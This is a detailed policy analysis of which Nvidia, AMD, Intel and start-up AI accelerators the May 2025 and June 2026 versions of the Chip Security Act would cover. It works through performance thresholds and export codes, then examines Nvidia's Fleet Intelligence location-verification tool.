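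## Nvidia's datacenter, workstation and gaming chips

Both versions of the Chip Security Act would cover the datacenter chips that bring in most of Nvidia's revenue. The May 2025 text also covers Nvidia's fastest gaming cards, but the June 2026 amendment leaves them out. Neither version clearly covers the H20, a datacenter chip that Nvidia designed for China and that has needed special attention from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) since April 2025.

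Public documents give export codes for only a few Nvidia products. The Houston affidavits, for example, use 4A090.a for the H200 and 3A090.a for one model of the A100. For other products, Nvidia's datasheets and architecture papers give the figures needed to work out which limits a chip meets, and therefore which group of codes probably applies.

### Datacenter chips

The rates below are dense ones, in trillions of operations per second.

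| Chip (generation) | Rate | TPP | Die area, mm² | Density | Limits it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| L4 (Ada Lovelace) | 242.5 at 8 bits | 1,940 | 294.5 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| L40 (Ada Lovelace) | 362 at 8 bits | 2,896 | 608.5 | 4.8 | 3A090.b |
| L40S (Ada Lovelace) | 733 at 8 bits | 5,864 | 608.5 | 9.6 | 3A090.a |
| H20 (Hopper) | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |
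| H200 (Hopper) | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 1,716 at most | 21 or more | 3A090.a |
| Rubin GPU (Rubin) | 35,000 at 4 bits | 140,000 | about 1,700 | about 80 | 3A090.a |

BIS seems to have set the thresholds in 3A090.a just below the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. The A100's TPP is 4% above the first threshold, and its density is 2% above the second. Nvidia's newer flagship chips are far above both. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so both chips have the same TPP, which is more than three times the first threshold.

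For the B200, Nvidia doesn't give an exact die area. It describes the chip as two dies at the "reticle limit", the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once, which is about 858 mm². Two such dies come to 1,716 mm², so the density is at least 21. The Rubin GPU also has two dies of about that size. Nvidia sells it together with its own Vera central processor under the name Vera Rubin, which was in full production by August 2026 according to NVIDIA (2026). Its TPP is 29 times the threshold. (Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second for running trained models, which would give a TPP of 200,000 if it counts as a dense rate.)

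The L4 is a low-power card for running trained models and processing video. Its TPP is far below 4,800, so it falls under 3A090.a only because its small die gives it a high performance density. If the same circuits took up 328 mm² instead of 294.5 mm², the density would fall below 5.92 and the chip would move to 3A090.b. Both versions of the bill would still cover it, because they refer to the whole of 3A090. An L4 shipped to Canada would need a security mechanism just as a Rubin GPU would, although it takes about 72 L4s to match one Rubin GPU's TPP.

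The L4 is slower than the H20, which meets neither set of limits, and has less than a tenth of the H20's memory bandwidth, at 300 gigabytes per second against 4,000. The two chips are treated differently only because their dies differ in size.

### The H20 and the letter of April 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 after BIS tightened its controls in October 2023. It uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100, with most of the computing power disabled:

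TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

At that density, a chip falls under 3A090.b only if its TPP is at least 2,400. The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below that threshold. It would be covered if it ran at 300 trillion operations per second instead of 296.

Nvidia did not cut the H20's memory or its links to other chips in the same way. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 (4,000 gigabytes per second versus 3,350), and NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, runs at 900 gigabytes per second on both. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model runs, so the H20 is rather good for running large models, though poor for training them.

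BIS controlled the H20 without amending the Commerce Control List. On 9 April 2025 the government informed Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China or any other country in group D:5, or to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there. The requirement also covered any other circuit that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to a securities filing by NVIDIA (2025). The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely.

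An "is informed" letter imposed the requirement on the H20. NVIDIA (2025) told investors that in the quarter that ended on 27 April, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that by late July the administration had signalled that it might allow sales after all. The H20 thus went from freely exportable to blocked to possibly exportable within four months, without any change to the thresholds in 3A090.

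The May 2025 text would miss the H20 because it covers products by classification number, and the letter did not give the H20 a new one. Cotton introduced the Senate bill a month after the letter, so the drafters could have taken the H20 into account. The bill's third limb doesn't bring in the H20 either, because it covers similar classification numbers rather than similar chips. A chip below the 3A090 limits usually falls under a much broader entry with light controls, such as 3A991. If 3A991 were "substantially similar" to 3A090, the bill would also cover a great many ordinary processors, including the gaming chips that BIS deliberately leaves out of 3A090.

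The bill's reporting duty applies to people who hold a licence or other authorization for a covered product. The H20 isn't a covered product, so an exporter that sent H20s to Shanghai under an individual licence would not have to report under the bill that the chips had gone missing, even though it would have the application, named user and approved address that the duty relies on.

### Whether "substantially similar" reaches it

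The June 2026 amendment strengthens the argument for covering the H20. Huizenga added "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" to the list of codes, so Commerce could now compare the H20 itself with a controlled chip.

The comparison would be close. A hypothetical chip with the same die running at 300 trillion operations per second would fall under 3A090.b, and no customer would notice the difference between it and the H20. Commerce could also point out that BIS had already judged the H20 dangerous enough to need a licence. But the H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, and Nvidia designed it to comply with a published limit.

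On the narrower reading, an item is "similar" if it meets the 3A090 limits but carries another code. The H20 does not meet those limits, so it would not qualify. The narrower reading is probably still the better one for the clause as a whole, but the H20 is the strongest case against it, because the government has said in writing that the thresholds missed something. As a middle position, Commerce might treat a chip as similar only if BIS has named it, or its bandwidth, in a letter. Companies that had received a letter would then know whether their chips were covered, but others might not.

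Congress could settle the matter with a clause covering any chip for which BIS has, by individual notice, required a licence because of the chip's performance. BIS could settle it more simply by adding a bandwidth test to 3A090, which would then apply under both versions of the bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act already has such a test, and it would cover the H20, whose memory bandwidth is nearly three times the threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second.

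The Chip Security Act would perhaps be only slightly weaker if it didn't cover the H20. The June amendment requires a way to check whether someone has *illegally* diverted a product to a destination of concern, and an H20 that reaches a Chinese buyer under a licence is in China legally. Such a mechanism would matter mainly for H20s sold elsewhere and then smuggled into China, but Nvidia made the chip for the Chinese market.

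The gap matters more as a precedent for later chips. According to Faisal, Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, so it has a commercial reason to keep designing chips below the thresholds. A future chip like that could also sell well in Malaysia or Thailand, and neither version of the bill would clearly require anyone to track it.

### Gaming cards on either side of 4,800

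For gaming cards, Nvidia advertises a figure called "AI TOPS", which needs some care. It is a sparse rate, and its bit length differs between generations: 8 bits for the RTX 40 series and 4 bits for the RTX 50 series. To get TPP, one has to halve the figure and then multiply by that bit length. For the RTX 5090, Nvidia advertises 3,352 AI TOPS:

TPP = 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

Someone who took the 3,352 for a dense 8-bit rate would get 26,816, four times too much.

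| Card | AI TOPS | TPP | Density | May 2025 text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 D | 1,177 | 4,708 | 7.7 | Outside | Outside |
| RTX 5090 D | 2,375 | 4,750 | 6.3 | Outside | Outside |
| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | 5,284 | 8.7 | Covered | Outside |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 6,704 | 8.9 | Covered | Outside |
| RTX PRO 6000, Workstation Edition | 4,000 | 8,000 | 10.7 | Covered | Probably outside |
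| RTX PRO 6000, Server Edition | 4,000 | 8,000 | 10.7 | Covered | Covered |

The RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D are versions for China. Their total processing performance (TPP) is 2% and 1% below 4,800, respectively. Their performance densities would still put them under 3A090.a if BIS did not exempt chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for datacenters.

The ordinary RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 have a total processing performance over 4,800, so BIS's exemption doesn't cover them. The May 2025 text has no datacenter test of its own, so it would require location verification on both cards. It would also cover a desktop PC containing either card, as a computer under 4A090.a. A small company in Texas that builds gaming PCs could not ship one to a customer in Canada until the PC had a location mechanism. Strictly, the same rule would apply to an American student taking such a PC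 to a university in Germany, because carrying goods abroad counts as exporting them and the text makes no exception for personal belongings.

The June amendment drops these cards because it covers only products for datacenters, whatever their speed. Nvidia would have good evidence that its gaming cards don't qualify, because the licence for its GeForce gaming drivers has forbidden most datacenter use since 2017. The amendment would not change the export controls. An RTX 5090 would remain at the 3A090.a level, and an exporter would still need a licence or a licence exception to send it to China.

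### One die in several products

The datacenter test is harder to apply than it appears from the table, because Nvidia uses the same die designs in gaming and datacenter products. Among its gaming cards, the RTX 4090 shares a die design with the L40 and L40S, the RTX 5090 with the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, and the RTX 4070 Ti with the L4.

The amendment excludes "integrated circuits" not designed or marketed for a data center. The RTX 5090 is covered if "integrated circuit" means the die, which Nvidia designed partly for servers. It is excluded if the term means the finished product, which Nvidia configures and sells for gaming.

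Existing practice favours the second answer. Nvidia has sold the RTX 4090 D openly in China since early 2024. The card's TPP and density would put it in 3A090.a if the L40S made its die count as a datacenter chip. BIS has had ample time to object, and Nvidia designed the card to stay within BIS's rules. A court would probably give the same words the same meaning in the Act.

The RTX PRO 6000, a professional card that Nvidia sells in separate workstation and server editions, is harder to classify. The editions differ in design, since the Server Edition has no fan and relies on the airflow of a server case. The Workstation Edition is probably outside the June amendment as long as nobody markets it for racks. But the amendment doesn't specify whose marketing counts. A server company might put eight Workstation Edition cards in a rack machine and advertise the machine for data centers without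 asking Nvidia.

In that situation the complete server would probably be covered as a computer under 4A090 designed for a data center, and so would a rack server with eight RTX 5090s. The cards would not be covered if they were shipped in their retail boxes. A smuggler could therefore avoid coverage by buying the cards separately and assembling the servers after they arrive, which isn't difficult.

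The June exclusions may exempt Nvidia's DGX Station, a desk-side computer for AI developers with a GB300, a datacenter-grade Blackwell processor. Nvidia advertises up to 20 petaflops at 4 bits. Even if half of that depends on sparsity, the TPP is 40,000, more than the B200's. The exclusions cover "products containing a covered integrated circuit" if the products are not for a data center, and a machine that stands under a desk arguably qualifies. Commerce could reply that the processor inside is a component designed for datacenters and still needs a mechanism. The text supports both readings, and the ambiguity matters because a DGX Station is much more attractive to smugglers than a gaming card.

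### Whether gaming cards are worth tracking

People in China use gaming cards for AI work. After the October 2023 controls, the trade press reported that workshops there were stripping down RTX 4090s and adding slimmer coolers so that several cards would fit in one server. Sellers also offer RTX 4090s with the memory doubled to 48 gigabytes, which helps little in games but a lot with language models. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in California charged two people with sending Nvidia chips, reportedly including H100s and RTX 4090s, to China without a licence.

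This evidence shows that buyers want the cards enough to rebuild them by hand, and that at least some alleged smugglers deal in both kinds of product. It doesn't show how many cards are involved.

The June exclusion also looks strange in places. An RTX 5090 has about a third more TPP than an A100. Yet the amendment would require a security mechanism for a 2020 A100 shipped to Japan but not for a container of new RTX 5090s shipped to Malaysia.

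The best argument for leaving gaming cards out is that TPP overstates what they can do together. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, and an H200 has 141. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes to hold them, so they would fit on eight H200s or 32 RTX 5090s. The eight H200s can exchange data over NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second. The gaming cards have no NVLink, so they exchange data through the computer's ordinary expansion slots at roughly 64 gigabytes per second in each direction. Training a large model on gaming cards would therefore be slow and wasteful, although they run small models well.

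Tracking gaming cards would also inconvenience many people who have nothing to do with AI. Inventories and audits suit a data center, where one operator holds thousands of chips in a locked building, but gamers are scattered, sell their cards second-hand and sometimes play offline. Only a location check over the internet could work for them, so a US rule would require people's home computers to report roughly where they were. A failed check would usually have an innocent cause, such as the owner having moved house.

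The exclusion seems right for single cards but wrong for bulk shipments. Commerce could distinguish the two by quantity, for example by requiring an inventory from any foreign buyer of more than a few hundred fast cards. But the June text leaves little room for such a rule, because the exclusion depends on what the seller designed and marketed the card for, regardless of order size.

### What Nvidia has said about tracking

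Nvidia has never said publicly that it could meet the bill's requirements. The evidence that it can comes mostly from Bill Foster's account of private technical discussions. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Foster recalling Nvidia's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster added that Nvidia never put this in writing. The company did not respond to requests for confirmation.

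If Foster's account is right, it seems to conflict with the public position of the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs. In March 2026, the month of the committee vote, the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Both statements can be true, since the association also represents companies with far fewer engineers than Nvidia, and tracking can be technically possible without being reliable against smugglers. Foster is also a sponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in tracking being considered feasible.

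In December 2025, news reports described Nvidia software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. The software would be an optional update that drew on the GPU's confidential computing features, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. It would use the time delay in communication with Nvidia's servers, which is essentially the "ping" method that the June amendment lists. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to offer it on Blackwell chips first and was looking into older generations. Chinese regulators reportedly asked Nvidia for an explanation.

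In its own announcement that month, Nvidia presented the software as a tool for keeping large fleets of GPUs healthy. The company stressed that customers would choose whether to install it, that it could read GPU data but not change settings, and that Nvidia's GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The software is now called Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia offers it for free.

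In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its location verification tool. It said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs and that it would keep checking chips at customers' sites. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company gave no start date. Nvidia may have taken a similar step earlier in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

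### Which chips Fleet Intelligence covers

Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of Nvidia's datacenter-class GPUs: Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On the last two it also offers "attestation", a cryptographic check of a chip's identity and firmware. The check runs in four steps, which NVIDIA describes in a post for developers:

1. A small program on the customer's server asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
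2. The GPU signs them with a certificate that Nvidia built into the chip.
3. The program sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia service.
4. The service compares them with the values that Nvidia expects for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs daily or on demand. A passing result is good evidence that a genuine, unaltered Nvidia chip is present and working, but it doesn't show where the chip is. The developer post describes a dashboard that groups machines by location, but the customer assigns each machine to a group when enrolling it. Nvidia would also need the timing method to get independent evidence of location.

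Set beside the two versions of the bill, the tool's coverage looks like this:

| Product | May 2025 text | June 2026 amendment | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, Rubin GPU | Covered | Covered | Yes, with attestation |
| H100, H200 | Covered | Covered | Yes, without attestation |
| H20 | Outside | Open to dispute | Yes, as a Hopper chip, without attestation |
| A100, L4, L40, L40S | Covered | Covered | No |
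| RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | Covered | Outside | No |

The missing attestation on Hopper chips is a serious weakness, because the alleged smuggling in both the Houston and New York cases included them. Without a signature from the chip, Nvidia has to trust a program that runs on the customer's machine. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can inspect it, but this also makes it easier for a dishonest operator to write a version that falsely reports a thousand H200s in Kuala Lumpur. People who were allegedly willing to set up thousands of dummy servers for an audit would have little difficulty doing this.

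Nvidia would have to extend the tool to the A100 and the Ada Lovelace chips, or its customers would have to comply in some other way. Customers could do so fairly easily under the June amendment, which accepts inventories and audits. The tool's lack of support for these chips would have been a bigger problem under the May 2025 text, which required location verification for every covered product within 180 days.

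Timing doesn't have to be very precise for the bill's purposes, because the June amendment is concerned only with diversion to places like Shenzhen. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of timing at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is easily enough to tell Shenzhen from Singapore, though not to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

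A larger limitation is that Nvidia's requirement applies only to neoclouds from outside the United States. As announced, it doesn't apply to a Malaysian bank that buys its own servers, a reseller in Singapore, or an American cloud company's data center in Johor. A smuggler who can no longer pose as a neocloud might therefore pose as a manufacturer or a university. The June amendment would apply to covered chips abroad regardless of who held them, though Commerce could require less of the American cloud company.

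*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an early reaction from one of Nvidia's business partners, Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new US licence rules were "vilifying an entire region" and called them another hurdle for honest customers. But the company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that would help those customers get approval for their GPUs. This is roughly the bargain the bill's sponsors have predicted since May 2025, in which buyers accept more tracking in return for easier access to chips.

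Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to *operate* an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Fleet Intelligence could not enforce that requirement in its present form, because it only reads data and cannot stop a chip from working.

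## AMD, Intel and the accelerator start-ups

Almost every datacenter accelerator that AMD, Intel and the start-ups sell falls within both versions of the Chip Security Act, usually by a wide margin. The doubtful cases are Intel's largest ordinary server processors, an older Tenstorrent chip, some of Qualcomm's cards and the MI308, which AMD made for China. Neither version exempts small companies or small shipments.

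### AMD's Instinct accelerators

Instinct is AMD's line of datacenter accelerators. For the MI300X, a datasheet from AMD gives a dense rate of 2,614.9 trillion operations per second at 8 bits:

TPP = 2,614.9 × 8 ≈ 20,919

The MI300X's total processing performance (TPP) is more than four times the threshold in 3A090.a.1. AMD builds the chip from a dozen chiplets, which are small dies joined in one package, but it could not avoid 3A090.a by counting them separately. AMD itself describes the chip as "a single logical processor". Each of the eight compute chiplets would also fall under 3A090.a on its own, because it has a TPP of about 2,615 on roughly 115 mm², a performance density of almost 23.

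The density of the MI300X is uncertain because it depends on which dies count as logic dies. Its eight compute chiplets total about 920 mm². They sit on four larger dies, totalling about 1,480 mm², that hold cache, memory controllers and links. The density is 8.7 if all twelve count and 22.7 if only the compute chiplets do. The Chip Security Act would cover the chip either way. But the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act bans sales to China at a density of 21, so which dies count could decide whether AMD may ever get a licence to sell the chip there.

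The MI325X has the same processor with more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named it, alongside Nvidia's H200, in the January 2026 rule that eased licensing for China. The rule's TPP ceiling of 21,000 is only 0.4% above the MI325X's TPP, so BIS probably chose it with this chip in mind. BIS also describes the MI325X in the rule as an advanced computing item, which is good public evidence that the chip belongs in the 3A090 family.

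Bit length matters more than usual for the MI355X. AMD lists its dense rate as about 5,033 teraflops at 8 bits and 10,066 teraflops at both 6 and 4 bits.

| Bit length | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,033 | 40,264 |
| 6 | 10,066 | 60,396 |
| 4 | 10,066 | 40,264 |

The TPP is the highest result, about 60,400. The 6-bit rate is so high because AMD runs 6-bit and 4-bit operations on the same circuits, as SemiAnalysis' *AMD Advancing AI* explains. Nvidia's B200 runs 6-bit operations on the same circuits as 8-bit ones, at the same speed.

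AMD could lose sales of a smaller card, the MI350P, because it designed these chips to run 6-bit arithmetic at twice the 8-bit rate. Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350P PCIe AI accelerator card with 144GB of HBM3E* gives the card half the specifications of the MI350X. Its listed 8-bit rate of 4,600 teraflops appears to assume sparsity, so the dense rate is about 2,300 and the 8-bit TPP is 18,400, under BIS's ceiling for easier China licences. But half of the MI350X's dense 6-bit rate is about 4,600 teraflops, which gives a TPP of roughly 27,700 and puts the card over the ceiling, even though few customers may use the 6-bit format.

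AMD's newest generation exceeds every threshold by an even wider margin. The company has announced 20,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the MI455X, which gives a TPP of 160,000 if that figure is for dense operations.

AMD also sells Versal chips, many of them field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits customers can reconfigure after purchase. In its annual report for 2025, AMD said the October 2023 controls prevent it from shipping "certain" Versal FPGAs to China without a licence, but it did not list the models. Both versions of the bill would probably cover those models in server cards. The June 2026 amendment would exclude any that AMD designs and markets only for uses such as radar or mobile networks. Its exclusion for central processing units would not apply, since an FPGA is not a microprocessor.

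### The MI308

AMD made the MI308 by slowing down the MI300 to fit under the export thresholds, according to Asia Times. In April 2025 the US government required a licence to export the chip to China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, but BIS did not change the thresholds. Global Trade Alert's *Government imposes export license requirement on AMD's MI308 chips to China* records the measure as specific to one firm, which fits an "is informed" letter like the one Nvidia received for the H20.

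AMD's public statements about the restriction don't give the chip's TPP, but the rules put a limit on it. A datacenter chip in 3A090.a cannot go to China under a licence exception, and AMD described the April requirement as new. The MI308's TPP must therefore be below 4,800, less than 23% of the MI300X's. That leaves two possibilities:

- The MI308 is outside 3A090 altogether. If AMD kept all of the MI300X's silicon, about 2,400 mm², the TPP must then be below 3,840, because a higher figure would bring the density to 1.6 and the chip into 3A090.b.
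- The MI308 is in 3A090.b, and AMD exported it under Notified Advanced Computing, the exception that requires advance notice to BIS. AMD's annual report mentions filing such notices but does not connect them with this chip.

Under the second possibility, both versions of the Act would cover the MI308. The first seems more likely, because AMD designed the chip to fit the limits and Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* describes the April controls as covering the H20 "and their equivalents". If so, the May 2025 text would not cover the MI308, just as it does not cover the H20, and the June amendment would cover either chip only if Commerce reads "substantially similar" broadly. The AI OVERWATCH Act would cover the MI308 by memory bandwidth if AMD kept at least 27% of the MI300X's 5,300 gigabytes per second.

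AMD took about $800 million in charges in the second quarter of 2025, then received some licences and began shipping late in the year. It reported about $390 million in MI308 sales to China in the fourth quarter.

### Radeon cards and combined processors

Neither version of the bill covers AMD's Radeon gaming cards. The Radeon RX 9070 XT performs about 195 dense teraflops at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 3,120. Its die is about 357 mm², so its performance density is 8.7, high enough to meet 3A090.a. The card is exempt because it is a gaming card with a TPP under 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 5090 is also a gaming card, but its TPP is above that limit, so the May 2025 text covers it. If AMD sold the RX 9070 XT's die on a card for server racks, both versions would cover that card.

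It is less clear whether Huizenga's June amendment would cover the MI300A. The amendment excludes central processing units and other microprocessors unless they are GPUs or "similar products". *Execution-Centric Characterization of FP8 Matrix Cores, Asynchronous Execution, and Structured Sparsity* (2026) describes the MI300A as combining 24 central processor cores with six graphics dies and 128 gigabytes of shared memory. AMD calls the chip an accelerated processing unit (APU). It needs no separate central processor, so AMD could argue that it is a microprocessor.

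The MI300A's TPP comes almost entirely from its graphics dies. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) measured 822 teraflops at 16 bits and reported that this was 83.9% of AMD's stated peak. That implies a peak of about 980 teraflops and a TPP of about 15,700. The 24 processor cores can each do about 128 8-bit operations per cycle at 3.7 GHz, which adds roughly 90 to the TPP, or 0.6%. Because more than 99% of its arithmetic comes from graphics dies, the MI300A is surely a "similar product" to a graphics processor, so the June amendment should cover it.

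In the same tests, the best 16-bit rate with AMD's own software library was 566 teraflops, 58% of the theoretical peak. The lower measured speed would not help AMD escape coverage, because BIS calculates TPP from the peak, and even 566 teraflops would give a TPP above 9,000.

### Intel

Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator runs at about 1,835 dense teraflops at 16 bits, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Its TPP is 29,360, so both versions cover it. Intel advertises the same speed at 8 bits, slightly below the H200's 1,979 teraflops, but Gaudi 3's TPP is almost twice the H200's. This is because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, and Gaudi 3, unlike most chips, is as fast at 16 bits as at 8. As a result, BIS's eased policy for China covers the H200 but not Gaudi 3.

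Some Intel graphics cards fall just below the thresholds. The Arc Pro B60, a workstation card, performs 197 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 1,576. No paragraph for processors starts below 1,600, so even a B60 in a server rack would be outside the named codes. Chips like this have generally fallen under 3A991.p, which has much lighter controls. That paragraph started at 8 trillion operations per second when BIS introduced it in 2022, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*. A phone can exceed that rate, so the paragraph covers far more than AI hardware.

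Intel's ordinary server processors, sold as Xeon, show why the June amendment excludes central processing units. Recent models have a small matrix unit in every core, called AMX, which can do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. The Xeon 6980P has 128 cores and a base clock of 2.0 GHz:

rate = 128 × 2,048 × 2.0 billion ≈ 524 trillion operations per second

TPP = 524 × 8 ≈ 4,190

The chip's dies total roughly 2,300 mm², so its performance density is about 1.8 and it meets the limits of 3A090.b. At 3.2 GHz, Intel's listed all-core turbo speed, its TPP would be about 6,700, which is over the threshold for 3A090.a. Heavy matrix work may lower the clock speed, so Intel could defend a lower figure. BIS's examples of 3A090 chips also omit central processors, though the list is not exhaustive. Still, read strictly, the May 2025 text would require location verification on a processor that companies buy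 for databases and websites.

AMD's competing EPYC 9965 has 192 cores but no matrix units. Even at its highest clock speed of 3.7 GHz, its TPP is about 1,460, so it falls outside coverage even without an exclusion.

The June amendment clearly excludes the Xeon 6980P when Intel ships it alone. Servers with two 6980Ps and no GPUs, which are already on sale, are less clearly excluded because the exclusion mentions only the processors.

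A test of "dominant function", which the amendment already uses for network switches, would separate central processors from accelerators better than a test of which part of the chip supplies most of the TPP. It would cover the MI300A, which mainly does large calculations on its graphics dies, and exclude the Xeon, which mainly runs general software. The TPP test would also cover the MI300A, but it would probably bring the Xeon back in, because most of a Xeon's TPP comes from its matrix units.

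Intel announced another datacenter chip, Crescent Island, in October 2025. The announcement gave the chip's memory capacity but not its arithmetic rates, so it does not contain enough information to classify the chip.

### The start-ups and Qualcomm

| Chip | Rate | TPP | Limits it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 125,000 at 16 bits, probably sparse | about 250,000 to 2,000,000 | 3A090.a |
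| Groq LPU, first generation | 750 at 8 bits | 6,000 | 3A090.a |
| SambaNova SN40L | 638 at 16 bits | 10,208 | 3A090.a |
| Tenstorrent Wormhole, n150 card | 262 at 8 bits | 2,096 | Neither, narrowly |
| Tenstorrent Blackhole, p100a card | 664 at 8 bits | 5,312 | 3A090.a |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Pro | 400 at 8 bits | 3,200 | 3A090.a or 3A090.b |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra, each of four chips | 217.5 at 8 bits | 1,740 | Depends on die area |

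**Cerebras** makes one chip from almost a whole silicon wafer. The advertised rate would give a TPP of 2 million. A more cautious estimate assumes that each of its 900,000 cores does eight 16-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle at about 1.1 GHz, which gives a dense rate of about 15,800 teraflops and a TPP of about 253,000. The chip covers 46,225 mm², so its density on that estimate is 5.5, below the 5.92 in 3A090.a.2. A rule based on density alone would therefore treat it as less sensitive than Nvidia's low-power L4, but the separate TPP threshold prevents this.

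**Groq** designed its first chip for an older 14-nanometre process, but the chip still exceeds the 4,800 TPP threshold because of its 8-bit rate. Its 16-bit rate of 188 teraflops gives a TPP of only 3,008. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, while Groq stayed a separate company. Nvidia has since announced its own chip based on that technology, the Groq 3, which performs about 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 9,600. Nvidia, as the seller, would presumably handle compliance for the new chip, and Groq for the older chips it moves between data centers abroad.

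**SambaNova** says its newer chip, the SN50, is several times faster than the SN40L, so it too should be well within scope. Intel reportedly discussed buying the company in late 2025 but invested in it in early 2026 instead.

**Tenstorrent** has one chip that is covered and one that is not. The Wormhole die measures about 670 mm², which gives the n150 a performance density of 3.13, just below the 3.2 at which it would fall in 3A090.b. The n150 uses 72 of the die's 80 cores. With all 80 running at the same speed, the TPP would be about 2,330 and the density 3.5, so the same die would be covered in a datacenter server.

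Tenstorrent's newer Blackhole chip has a higher TPP than Nvidia's A100, though the p100a card that uses it launched at $999. The May 2025 text covers the card wherever Tenstorrent sells it. The June amendment probably excludes the card because it is a desktop product for developers, but covers Blackhole chips in the company's rack servers. Tenstorrent also licenses its designs to other chip makers, whose chips would be classified by the finished product's figures.

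**Qualcomm** is a large company best known for phone chips, but it is fairly new to selling datacenter accelerators. The Pro card's chip would need an area above 2,000 mm² to bring its density under 1.6. Chip-printing machines can't make a single die even half that size, so the chip must be in 3A090. The Ultra card uses four slower chips, and the thresholds apply to each chip rather than to the card's combined rate of 870. Each chip has a TPP of 1,740, so it would be outside 3A090 if its die were larger than 544 mm², in 3A090.b if the die were between 294 and 544 mm², and in 3A090.a if it were smaller. Without an official die area, an outsider can't classify the Ultra.

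It is equally hard to tell whether the Act would cover Qualcomm's next accelerators, the AI200 and AI250, because the October 2025 announcement gave figures for memory and power but not for arithmetic speed. The racks draw 160 kilowatts, so they almost certainly contain covered chips, though this is a guess based on power use. The first announced customer was Humain, a Saudi company, so the Act could apply from the first large deployment.

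### What the duty means for a small vendor

The May 2025 text treats a start-up's exports the same as Nvidia's, regardless of volume. The June amendment gives Commerce some flexibility, but none specifically for small companies. Huizenga's text would let Commerce vary the security mechanisms "by party" on grounds of national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. Cost is not one of those grounds, although Commerce's first report to Congress must recommend cost-effective mechanisms.

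The waiver would be even harder for a start-up to use, because one company's financial trouble wouldn't qualify. Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden United States competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers have failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the Act. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

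The Regulatory Flexibility Act might also help start-ups a little, because it normally requires agencies to study how a proposed rule would affect small businesses. BIS usually omits the study because the Export Control Reform Act exempts its rules from ordinary notice-and-comment procedure. The June amendment keeps that exemption but also requires Commerce to publish proposed regulations and seek public comment. A start-up could argue that this requirement makes the study mandatory.

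The main cost of a location check is probably fixed. A vendor has to write secure firmware, protect the keys that identify each chip and run or rent trusted servers around the world. If this costs $5 million, it would add $5 per chip for a vendor that exports a million chips, but $1,000 per chip for one that exports 5,000. An extra $1,000 would double the price of a p100a, but it would be tolerable for an H100, which costs $25,000 to $30,000 according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

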